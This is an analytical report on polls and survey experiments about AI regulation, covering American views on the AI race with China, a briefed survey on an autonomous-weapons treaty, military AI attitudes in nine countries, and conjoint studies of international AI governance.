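Most Americans don't seem to believe that the United States has a lead over China in AI to give up for safety. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the non-partisan Pew Research Center reports that 36% of US adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 through a standing panel that it recruits at random.

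Change Research asked voters whether they would accept stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result, but this trade-off differs depending on which country a voter thinks is ahead. Someone who believes that China is already ahead sees no American lead to lose, so choosing the rules is easy. The same belief could make another voter more anxious to catch up. We can't tell which reaction is more common without a poll that asks the same people both who is ahead and whether they would accept stricter rules.

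Even the belief that China is ahead depends on the question. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, which covers another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reports that just over half of American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI power. Pew's "not sure" and "about equal" options don't fully explain the difference, because three quarters of those who named one country in Pew's survey named China. People may have associated "dominant" with large companies and money, and "more advanced" with technical skill. Of the other countries Public First surveyed, only Japan, India and Vietnam had majorities that saw the United States as dominant.

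Pew also asked how much the lead matters. For 43% of Americans it is extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all. The groups differ widely:

| Group | Extremely or very important that the US leads |
|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 34% |
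| Ages 18–29 | 26% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% |
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 36% |
| With a bachelor's degree | 50% |
| Without a bachelor's degree | 39% |

The 20-point party gap is about as wide as the one on coordination in Fox's poll, but the age pattern differs. Older Americans are more than twice as likely as the youngest to put great weight on leading, yet voters aged 65 and over were, if anything, slightly more willing to coordinate with other countries. People who care about an American lead do not necessarily oppose international rules.

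### Wanting both

Americans can consistently want both AI safety and a lead over China. They may expect tested products to sell better, or they may see a Chinese lead as a danger because a rival's armed forces would have the most capable AI. The United States could also pursue both goals by holding China back, for example by restricting chip exports, while regulating AI at home.

Change Research found this combination in an earlier survey of 2,299 registered voters, conducted from 23 to 28 March 2025. A majority preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and to slow China's development. Because both majorities came from the same sample, at least some voters held both views. Swartz concludes that most people choose safety only when a pollster forces them to rank it against a lead over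 China.

Rating aims separately doesn't show which one people would choose if they had to. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked Americans in October 2026 how important various aims should be to the US government. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. These figures imply that at least roughly a quarter of adults gave both human control and competition with China a high rating.

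The same caution applies to a survey that Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. More Americans supported safeguards on AI than believed it important for the country to lead China in technology, but respondents never had to choose between the two. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that restrictions are popular.

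### Slower at home, limited from abroad

Majorities for caution can't be counted as support for a treaty, because many voters who favor caution also want the United States to act alone. In Fox's May poll, the same 1,002 voters answered both kinds of question. Eight in ten put protecting the public ahead of innovation, and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of voters must have given both answers. Among Republicans, 77% put the public first and about 60% preferred independence, so more than a third gave both answers.

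These voters presumably object to outsiders having a say. Congress can repeal an American law if it turns out badly or if China pulls ahead. An international agreement is harder to leave, and it may give foreign officials some influence over what American companies do.

The error can also run the other way. In a question about losing the lead, the respondent has to assume that China carries on while the United States holds back. An international limit would be meant to prevent exactly that, since it would bind China as well. Someone who refuses to slow down alone might gladly slow down together. Here is how four invented voters would answer the two kinds of question:

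| What the voter wants | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Coordinate or act independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI, by American law and by treaty | Yes | Coordinate |
| Limits on AI, but only under American law | Yes | Act independently |
| Limits on AI only if China accepts them too | No | Coordinate |
| No limits on AI | No | Act independently |

Only the voters in the first and third rows would back a treaty that includes China. A poll about losing the lead counts the voters in the first and second rows as cautious, so it includes one who would reject the treaty and misses one who would support it. The size of each group among real voters is unknown, and the polls on falling behind can't be used to estimate it because none offered a limit that China would share.

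The same problem applies to the answers of the nearly half of Trump voters who told Public First that the United States must not fall behind. Some of them may want no limits, while others may only be refusing to accept limits before other countries do.

### How far safety comes first

The claim that voters put safety before the race is right about some policies and doubtful about others. Support depends on how strong the measure is and on what people would have to give up for it:

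| What respondents weighed | Poll | For caution or coordination | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 86% | 9% |
| Protecting public interests, or promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 80% | 19% |
| Pausing development, or continuing it for its benefits | Politico and Public First, six countries, September 2026 | 45–51% | 31–40% |
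| International coordination on AGI, or full US control | Fathom, spring 2026 | 49% | 41% |
| Coordinating AI regulation with other countries, or acting independently | Fox News, May 2026 | 51% | 49% |

The samples and wording differ too much for small gaps between rows to be meaningful, but the gap between the top two rows and the rest is about 30 points. Americans readily accept slower progress in exchange for rules that companies must follow, but they are divided over halting development and over losing national control. Fathom found both patterns in a single survey. Support for accountability and verification barely changed when the questions mentioned drawbacks such as legal liability and slower innovation, while the closest results all involved American leadership, national control or commercial competition.

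About two thirds of Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore, but only 48% wanted a pause. So at least one in six saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. They may doubt that a pause would work, or think it would only let someone else develop the dangerous AI.

The evidence on Republicans is harder to reconcile. Change Research found that more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them, even if China might take the lead as a result, but nearly half of Trump voters in the Politico poll were unwilling to let the country fall behind. Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same group, and by September Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax, which may have swayed some of his supporters. The wording probably mattered too. Change Research asked about a policy that might lose the United States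 its lead, while the Politico question was about falling behind itself, so a voter could support the policy and still object to falling behind.

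## Briefed respondents and the treaty to ban autonomous weapons

In a 2025 public consultation survey, 74% of Americans wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that can fire on a target without a human decision. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had first briefed the respondents, who read that countries that stayed out of the treaty or cheated on it would gain an advantage. This makes the result harder to dismiss than one from an ordinary support-or-oppose question, but the briefing left out several points that opponents would raise.

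### How the survey worked

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults online from 30 July to 7 August 2025. They came from several opt-in panels, and the stated margin of error is 3 points. The questionnaire, published as *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took about 20 minutes and shows what respondents read at each step.

Respondents began with a general introduction to AI, which described benefits, such as detecting tumours earlier, and then dangers, including the fear among some experts that highly autonomous AI could escape human control. It added that other experts think these fears are exaggerated. For most proposals, respondents then read a description, rated each argument from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing", and scored the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10 before voting.

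In *Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the programme's previous AI survey, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) explain that experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text. The programme revised it in response, so that the briefing would be balanced and each side would recognise its strongest arguments. It also ran a readability test to check that someone with a high-school education could follow the material.

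### The arguments and the vote

The weapons treaty was the last proposal in the 2025 survey, after five for regulating AI inside the United States. The treaty would let weapons use AI to search for targets and aim at them, but the decision to fire would be left to a person. A UN agency would enforce this rule. Member countries would have to disclose how their weapons use AI and let the agency inspect them, and countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to adopt the same ban.

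Respondents rated four arguments, in this order:

| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate on their own are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands of civilians | 48% | 81% |
| Against: AI is more accurate than soldiers and keeps them safer, and countries that stay out or cheat would gain an advantage | 22% | 60% |
| Against: existing treaties already prohibit weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets | 24% | 64% |
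| For: existing law is not enough, because nobody will know how well the weapons work until they are in battle | 34% | 74% |

Many respondents found arguments on both sides convincing. The shares who found it convincing that existing law is enough and that it isn't add up to 138%, so at least 38% of respondents must have found both arguments convincing. People can find an argument convincing without accepting its conclusion, so the 60% and 64% who found the arguments against the treaty convincing don't show that most people opposed it at some point. Comparing the two sides is more useful. About twice as many respondents found the opening argument for the treaty "very convincing" as found either argument against it very convincing.

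In the final vote, 74% were in favour and 26% opposed. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed, whereas in Fox's poll on coordinating AI regulation they were about 20 points apart. Support was lower among independents, at 63%. It was higher among people with a postgraduate degree (87%) than among those with no more than a high-school education (69%).

The acceptability scores suggest that some of these votes were lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 66% of respondents scored the treaty above 5, so at least 8% voted for it despite rating it as tolerable at best. Only 16% scored it below 5, so at least 10% voted against it despite rating it as tolerable or better.

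### What the briefing left out

Respondents did hear the main strategic objection, that restraint helps enemies who don't share it, but only as a general warning about "countries or terrorist groups". The warning didn't mention China or Russia or include an estimate of how likely cheating would be. The same paragraph also claimed that AI weapons would be more accurate and would keep soldiers off the battlefield, so its 60% rating doesn't measure how many people worried about cheating in particular.

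More seriously, respondents knew about the inspections from the description, but neither opposing argument mentioned them. The treaty would let a UN agency examine American weapons, and an opponent in the Senate would surely say that this exposes military secrets and gives foreigners power over the country's defence. The questionnaire's footnotes cite a 2023 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as the main source for both opposing arguments, which may explain why they are so narrow.

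The briefing also left out the US government's opposition to a ban. The programme's press release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes this opposition and adds that the United States has been developing autonomous weapons since 2023 under the Pentagon's Replicator programme. Many voters take their lead from politicians they trust, so the small gap between the parties could widen if a president campaigned against the treaty.

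The order of the material may also have raised support for the treaty. Respondents first read about AI programs that wrongly accused people of fraud and refused valid insurance claims, and the last argument before the vote was in favour of the treaty. Support for the five domestic proposals ranged from 74% to 80%, so the treaty, at 74%, tied with the least popular of them. Independents and less educated respondents were less supportive of most of these proposals too. Some of the treaty's support may therefore reflect a general readiness to regulate AI rather than a considered view of weapons.

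Respondents voted on whether the United States should "actively work" with other nations to create a treaty. That commits the country only to negotiations, so someone could favour them and still oppose a treaty that China refused to sign. The survey also had no comparison group that voted without a briefing, so it can't show how much the briefing changed people's opinions.

### Lower support than in 2024

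The programme had described almost the same treaty in its survey of 16–23 February 2024, when Kull and colleagues found 81% in favour. The 7-point fall is larger than the roughly 3.5 points that chance alone might produce, based on the stated margins of error. But the samples differed, since the earlier survey covered 3,610 registered voters from a single panel supplier and the later one covered all adults, registered or not.

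The change of sample probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because it affected the domestic proposals too and support for those moved by 4 points at most. The party results point to another explanation:

| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Government audits | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
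| Disclosure of training data | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | 85% | 77% |

Democrats became less supportive of all four proposals. Republicans became more supportive of the three domestic ones, roughly offsetting the drop, but not of the treaty. A Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House between the two surveys, and people may be more willing to give the federal government new powers when their own party runs it. Republicans would not have that reason to support a UN agency. This explanation is a guess based on two surveys, and it would take a third to show whether support for the treaty is really declining.

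### A vote on a treaty for large-scale AI

The 2024 survey also came fairly close to a deliberative vote on global AI rules. The 77% who backed an international agency were judging a full treaty, which Kull and colleagues reproduce in their report. Its members would agree on regulations to make sure that large-scale AI programs could always be shut down by humans, were secure against hackers, and had no serious unintended effects. The agency would inspect each member's projects and help fix any problems. Members would have to disclose information about their programs, and countries outside the treaty would face pressure to do the same.

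Before voting, respondents read that more than half of AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, possibly including human extinction, and that some experts find such fears unrealistic. They then rated one argument for the treaty and one against, and majorities in both parties found each convincing. In the final vote, 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats favoured the treaty.

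This is better evidence of public support for an AI treaty with inspections than the short polls. The description compared the treaty with earlier ones on nuclear and biochemical weapons and didn't name the International Atomic Energy Agency, so misunderstanding of that agency's powers is unlikely to explain the result. Support was only 4 points lower than for the weapons treaty in the same survey, although experiments suggest that people want international rules more for warfare than for other uses of AI. But the treaty with inspections set no penalty for members that broke the rules, and the programme left the question out of its 2025 survey.

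A citizens' assembly would be a harder test because its members, usually chosen by lot, meet over several days, question experts and argue with one another before they vote. The Maryland respondents read alone, couldn't ask what would happen if China refused an inspection, and didn't have to defend their answers to anyone who disagreed.

### Weapons polls without a briefing

Campaigners for a ban were citing opinion polls long before the Maryland surveys. The polling company Ipsos ran several multi-country polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty. In January 2019, after one poll showed strong public opposition to the weapons, an Amnesty International official called the governments blocking a ban "totally out of step with public opinion" (Common Dreams, *Call for Global Ban as Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition*, 2019). At that time 28 countries supported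 a ban.

More than a hundred countries had backed a treaty to ban autonomous weapons by 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel had not. Public opposition to the weapons evidently hasn't been enough to persuade the countries most likely to build them.

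Support in recent American polls varies widely with the question asked, and is highest for the principle of human control. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey for the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports 75% support for "meaningful human judgment" in a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

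These figures are close to the Maryland programme's 74%, even though these respondents had no briefing and their questions mentioned no treaty. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but many Maryland respondents may have mainly supported the principle that a human should decide, and treated the UN agency as a detail.

People are more divided on building the weapons. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when respondents considered that other nations might develop them first. In the ITIF (2026) survey, only 21% supported both developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Much of the difference from Gallup's 39% is probably because deployment is a bigger step than development.

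The increase in Gallup's poll fits earlier academic work. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an experiment, published in 2016, on how threats and military usefulness affect opposition to autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites this experiment among studies showing that people who feel more threatened are more supportive of military force and new military technology. It also cites later work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which found that some opponents object on moral grounds to removing humans from life-and-death decisions, while the opposition of others depends on how well the weapons would work.

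The second kind of opposition could weaken as the technology improves. Three quarters of respondents in the ITIF survey said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. Some of them would presumably reconsider if it became reliable. A treaty that depends on their support may be easier to pass now than in ten years.

### Military AI in nine countries

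Autonomous weapons are only a small part of military AI, and people worry much less about the rest. Jungherr and his co-authors surveyed 9,000 people through Ipsos between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected any data.

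Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Jungherr and colleagues report these averages, to which the last column adds whether the treaty in the Maryland survey would allow each use:

| Use of AI | UK | US | Taiwan | Allowed by the Maryland treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.40 | Yes |
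| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.36 | Yes |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.38 | Yes |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.28 | Yes |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 5.06 | No |

The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the UK. (The paper puts the middle at 3.5, but the middle of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) American ratings of the autonomous system varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points, so many people were strongly for or against it. About one in five Americans gave no rating.

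Support for the six uses taken together was most strongly associated with a belief that AI benefits society. People who scored one point higher on that belief rated military AI 0.45 points higher, other things being equal. Willingness to use military force came second, at 0.17 points. A moral objection to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to the overall rating, although it was associated with lower ratings of the autonomous system itself.

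Two results went against the researchers' expectations. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected rival armies to use it too. Those with more confidence in international rules and institutions were also slightly more supportive. The survey can't show what causes these links, and it had no question about a treaty. Still, the second result suggests that people who have confidence in international rules don't necessarily want to keep AI out of the armed forces.

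### How people can back a ban and accept military AI

These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because the Maryland treaty would ban only the least popular of the six uses in the table. Someone can want the army to use AI to read satellite images and pick out targets, and still insist that a soldier decide when to fire.

The sixth use is harder to explain. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. Some may have contradicted themselves, but the question described a "defense system" on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to attack a city. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have shown a closer link to moral objections.

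People may also be answering two different questions, one about the world they want and one about what their army needs in the world as it is. Suppose a voter would prefer that no country have autonomous weapons, but would rather every country have them than only the enemy. That voter would back a treaty in the Maryland survey. In Gallup's poll, the voter could oppose American development at first and support it once other nations went ahead. The ITIF survey suggests that both concerns are common, with 54% of Americans very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement and 53% about other nations using military AI against the United States.

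If many people think this way, support for a ban depends on believing that rivals will keep to it, which should be hardest for people who live near a hostile power. The nine-country survey supports this only in part. In Taiwan, which faces a threat from China, people rated the autonomous system at 5.06, well above the American figure. But Finland, which shares a long border with Russia, averaged 4.22, lower than Spain's 4.87.

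## Experiments on the terms of a global AI agreement

In the University of Maryland survey, Americans voted on a whole treaty, so the result can't show which of its terms persuaded them. A conjoint experiment can show this because it varies the terms at random. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of conference slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, describes one they ran in six countries in 2024. Respondents preferred agreements with many member countries, UN leadership and some form of enforcement. The slides are the only detailed account found. They make the direction of the main results clear but not the exact size, because their charts have no printed values.

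### What respondents compared

The polling firm Respondi surveyed 45,135 adults online between June and August 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, an average of about 7,500 per country. These six countries account for more than three quarters of global investment in AI development. Respondi matched the samples to the population on region and on social and demographic characteristics. People without internet access couldn't take part, and they make up a far larger share of the population in India than in Japan.

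Respondents saw pairs of proposals for governing AI internationally and chose one from each pair. Four features varied at random:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Participating countries | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of 195 |
| Who writes the proposal | The UN, the EU, the US, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

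The slides don't define the types of enforcement. Presumably, domestic enforcement means each government would police its own companies, multilateral enforcement means a group of states would police them, and global enforcement means a worldwide body would.

These values combine into 480 possible agreements (4 × 5 × 4 × 6). Each person appears to have judged three pairs, for about 135,000 choices in all. If the six samples were equal in size, about 9,000 of the proposals shown in each country named the UN as leader, enough to measure its marginal mean there to within roughly 1 percentage point.

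Adding features makes the proposals more realistic but harder to compare. In a later experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used only three features with two values each to keep the task manageable. When proposals had four features with up to six values each, some people probably looked for the one or two features they cared about and ignored the rest.

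### Many members, led by the UN

Respondents' strongest preference was for broad participation. Gallego and colleagues had thought participation might matter because people may expect an agreement to work better when more countries join. But some respondents may have thought the proposal was sensible because 160 governments had accepted it. Membership is also the easiest feature to judge. Comparing 160 countries with 40 takes less thought than choosing between multilateral and global enforcement, so a hurried respondent might have gone by the number alone.

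Respondents can't tell from the number of members which countries have joined. An agreement among 160 countries could leave out both the United States and China, while one among 40 could include every country with a leading AI company. Someone who cares mainly about binding China may have assumed that the larger agreement would include it. The preference for broad participation is therefore only indirect evidence that support depends on what rivals do.

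Respondents across the six countries also preferred UN leadership, even though American and Chinese respondents could choose agreements led by their own government. The researchers had expected some people to worry that the United States or China would serve its own interests. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) likewise finds that geopolitical competition shapes whom people trust to govern AI.

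A preference for UN leadership may reflect dislike of the other possible leaders rather than admiration for the UN. Respondents choose one proposal from each pair, so the marginal means of the five possible leaders must average about 50%. If many respondents avoided proposals led by the United States or China, the UN's marginal mean would therefore rise.

The feature also covered who writes the proposal, not who runs the agreement afterwards. A respondent might want the UN to draft a treaty but object to UN officials inspecting data centres. The American answers may also be out of date, because respondents gave them before Donald Trump returned to the presidency and rejected global rules for AI.

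Experts who design agreements don't always share the public's preferences. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. The two would be the first members of its governing council, and each would check compliance independently. Other powerful states could join the council, but the draft favours a small number of parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The plan could be compatible with broad participation, since 160 countries could accept the limits while a few make the decisions, but it would be harder to reconcile with a preference for UN leadership.

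### Worried about weapons, keen on data protection

User data attracted the most support of the six subjects in the experiment. The researchers also asked respondents directly about their worries, having them rate their concern about seven risks from 1 to 4 and then rank their top three. But on this question, respondents most often mentioned autonomous weapons and job displacement.

Gallego and colleagues find this discrepancy puzzling and suggest that people may expect governance to work better for privacy. This is plausible because many countries already have data-protection laws, while it is hard to picture how a treaty would save someone's job.

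The two measures count people differently, which may be part of the explanation. The chart of top concerns is marked only up to 20%, and an even split among seven risks would give each about 14%, so the leading worry was probably the first choice of only about a fifth of respondents. In the conjoint experiment, everyone's choices count equally, and data protection could come out ahead if most people mildly favoured it. Weapons agreements also have opponents, since some people want their own army to have autonomous weapons, as the American polls found, while hardly anyone wants companies to misuse their data.

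The result is consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people prefer international to national rules most clearly in warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should regulate a given use of AI, whereas Gallego and colleagues asked which use an agreement should cover. Someone could think a treaty would be more useful for data protection than for weapons and still think national laws are a poor way to control weapons.

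### Two proposals, feature by feature

The following pair of proposals illustrates how the features combine. The proposals and all the numbers are invented. The last column shows how many percentage points each difference would add to or subtract from the share of people choosing Proposal A.

| Feature | Proposal A | Proposal B | Effect on A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries | 160 | 40 | +8 |
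| Who writes the proposal | The UN | The US | +6 |
| Enforcement | None | Global | −7 |
| Subject | Autonomous weapons | User data | −3 |

If the two proposals were identical, each would get 50%. The four effects add up to +4 points, so A gets 54% and B gets 46%. A wins because its larger membership and UN leadership more than make up for the 7 points it loses by having no enforcement. With global enforcement as well, A would get 61%.

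This sum assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. But people may like global enforcement when the UN leads and fear it when a rival does. Even a survey this large can't test every combination, because each of the 480 agreements would have appeared fewer than 100 times per country, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points.

The researchers also asked respondents to rate each proposal separately, because choices between two proposals can't show how many people support either. They concluded that support for global governance of AI was considerable, and somewhat higher among young and highly educated people.

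The researchers measured the share of respondents who supported at least four of the six proposals they saw. The chart's scale is marked up to 50%, so the share was probably not much more than half in any group. Supporting four of six is a demanding standard, because a quarter of the proposals had no enforcement and many had an unpopular leader or few members. The slides describe the rating scale as having 5 points in one place and as running from 0 to 10 in another, so it is unclear which ratings counted as support.

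A profile of Raviv by Columbia's Data Science Institute says the study found broad support for "inclusive, enforceable, and neutrally administered AI regulation". Those adjectives fit people's choices between proposals, but only the ratings measure how broad the support is.

### Enforcement in general and inspectors at home

Proposals with some form of enforcement got more support than proposals with none. In one respect this is better evidence than a poll asking whether countries should enforce an AI treaty, because people's tendency to agree with survey questions can't explain it. Enforcement was also only one of four features in the proposals, which made it less obvious to respondents what the researchers wanted to know.

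Even so, preferring enforcement doesn't necessarily mean accepting foreign inspections of data centres in one's own country. American and Chinese respondents could both choose an agreement with enforcement while each imagining penalties for the other country's companies. The experiment also didn't vary verification, so respondents never had to consider how anyone would discover a breach.

The proposals didn't mention drawbacks of enforcement, such as that inspectors might learn company secrets or that a country might have to delay a valuable product. Such omissions can greatly affect support. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to regulate it without government, in the same six countries between April and August 2024. In most policy areas, the arguments about costs reduced support for regulation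 the most. Those results are about government regulation in general, but opponents of an agreement that gives outsiders power over a country's companies would certainly also raise the loss of national control, which divided Americans in Fathom's survey.

Hypothetical proposals let researchers vary the terms precisely without respondents thinking of a particular existing plan, as Lundgren and Tallberg point out. An experimenter could use such proposals and still test consent to inspections. One version might let UN inspectors enter data centres in the respondent's own country, and another might limit them to reading reports from that country's government. Respondents would then say whether they would support each version, as well as which they prefer.

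Research on climate policy offers two further checks on whether people mean what they say. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes surveys by Fabre and colleagues in the United States and four Western European countries about a global climate scheme that would be costly to those countries. One check is a list experiment, in which respondents say how many policies on a list they support but not which ones. For half of them, the list also includes the climate scheme. If that half supports 2.5 policies on average and the other half supports 2.0, the difference implies that about 50% support the scheme, although nobody has had to say so openly.

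Fabre and colleagues found no sign that people had overstated their support to make a good impression. Six in ten respondents also preferred a political programme that included the scheme to one that didn't. The same method could test support for AI inspections by adding them to one of two otherwise identical party programmes. Voters would then weigh inspections alongside taxes, health care and the rest of a party's programme.

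### Nationalists and everyone else

Gallego and colleagues also compared the shares of nationalist and non-nationalist respondents who supported at least four of six proposals. Both groups judged proposals drawn at random from the same set, so a gap between them would suggest that one group was more willing to support global agreements in general, rather than that it saw more attractive ones.

Such a gap wouldn't show that nationalism itself changes people's views. Nationalists may be older or less educated than other people, and the researchers found somewhat more support among the young and highly educated. They mention age and education in their summary but not nationalism, which may mean the difference was small.

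Combining six countries can also distort the comparison. Suppose that researchers survey 1,000 people in each of two invented countries and find these levels of support:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalists | 45% of 700 people | 25% of 300 people | 39% of 1,000 people |
| Non-nationalists | 50% of 300 people | 30% of 700 people | 36% of 1,000 people |

Nationalists are 5 points less supportive than other people in each country, but 3 points more supportive in the combined sample because most of them live in Country 1, where support is higher overall. A researcher can avoid this error by comparing nationalists only with other people in the same country.

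A gap in overall support also doesn't show which terms nationalists dislike. Some might object to a rival leading the agreement, while others might object to a global body enforcing it. Comparing the two groups' marginal means for each feature would help tell these objections apart.

Even that comparison would miss people who would rather leave AI to national law, because every proposal in the experiment was international. Lundgren and Tallberg included national regulation as an option in December 2025. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

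## Experiments on national against international authority over AI

In a conjoint experiment in December 2025, people in seven countries slightly preferred international rules for AI to national ones. This preference was only about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety over innovation. Americans didn't share the preference for international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg released the study as a preprint in July 2026.

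### What respondents compared

The survey firm Dynata questioned 14,239 adults from its online panels, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, with the subjects in random order. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

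The proposals differed in whether the rules would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply at the national or international level. Respondents had read that each country sets national rules for itself, while many countries agree on international rules.

Participants read nothing about who would join, who would inspect or what would happen to a country that broke the rules. Technology firms developed half of the international proposals, so those look more like industry standards than a treaty. The international proposals in this experiment are therefore much vaguer than the treaty the Maryland respondents voted on.

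Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether international rules developed by governments, the combination closest to a treaty, were more popular than the separate effects of those two features would predict. They were 0.7 percentage points more popular, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Making rules international apparently changed support by about the same amount whether governments or companies developed them.

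### What a gap of 3 points means

Across all seven countries, respondents chose about 51.5% of the international proposals they saw and 48.5% of the national ones, where 50% would mean indifference. This gap of 2.9 points is called an average marginal component effect, which is the change in a proposal's chance of being chosen when one feature changes. The table gives the effect for each feature, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column shows how often people chose the proposal with the preferred value when the two proposals differed on that feature.

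| Preference | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Chosen when the proposals differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.5 | 11.6 to 13.4 | 60.9% |
| International over national | 2.9 | 2.1 to 3.8 | 52.6% |
| Government over companies | 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.8 | 52.5% |

The last column had to be calculated, because many pairs had two international or two national proposals. Three features with two values each make eight possible proposals, and the software never paired a proposal with an identical one. An international proposal could therefore face seven others, three international and four national. When two international proposals were paired, one won and the other lost, so their win rate in those pairs was 50%. If international proposals won a share *p* of their contests with national ones, their overall win rate was 3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *p*. Setting this equal to 51.5% gives a *p* of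 about 52.6%.

So if 100 people each had to pick between an international and a national proposal, about 53 would pick the international one. The size of the sample makes it very unlikely that this lead is due to chance, but it is still a small lead. Respondents chose whichever proposal appeared first 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's place on the screen mattered about twice as much as whether its rules were international. (This habit doesn't bias the results, because international and national proposals were equally likely to come first.)

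Careless answers could make the measured preference for international rules weaker than the real one. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. If half of all answers in the seven-country experiment were random, the other half would have to favour international rules by about 55 to 45 to produce the observed 52.6%, which would still be a fairly even split.

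The preference for international rules may be weaker still among voters, because it grew as respondents moved through the experiment. It was 2.8 points stronger in the last subject a person saw than in the first, which implies a gap of roughly 2 points at the start and 5 at the end. Respondents may have needed practice before they paid attention to whether rules were national or international, or they may have seen the word "international" so often that it began to look like the expected answer. A voter who hears about one proposal on the news is more like a respondent at the start.

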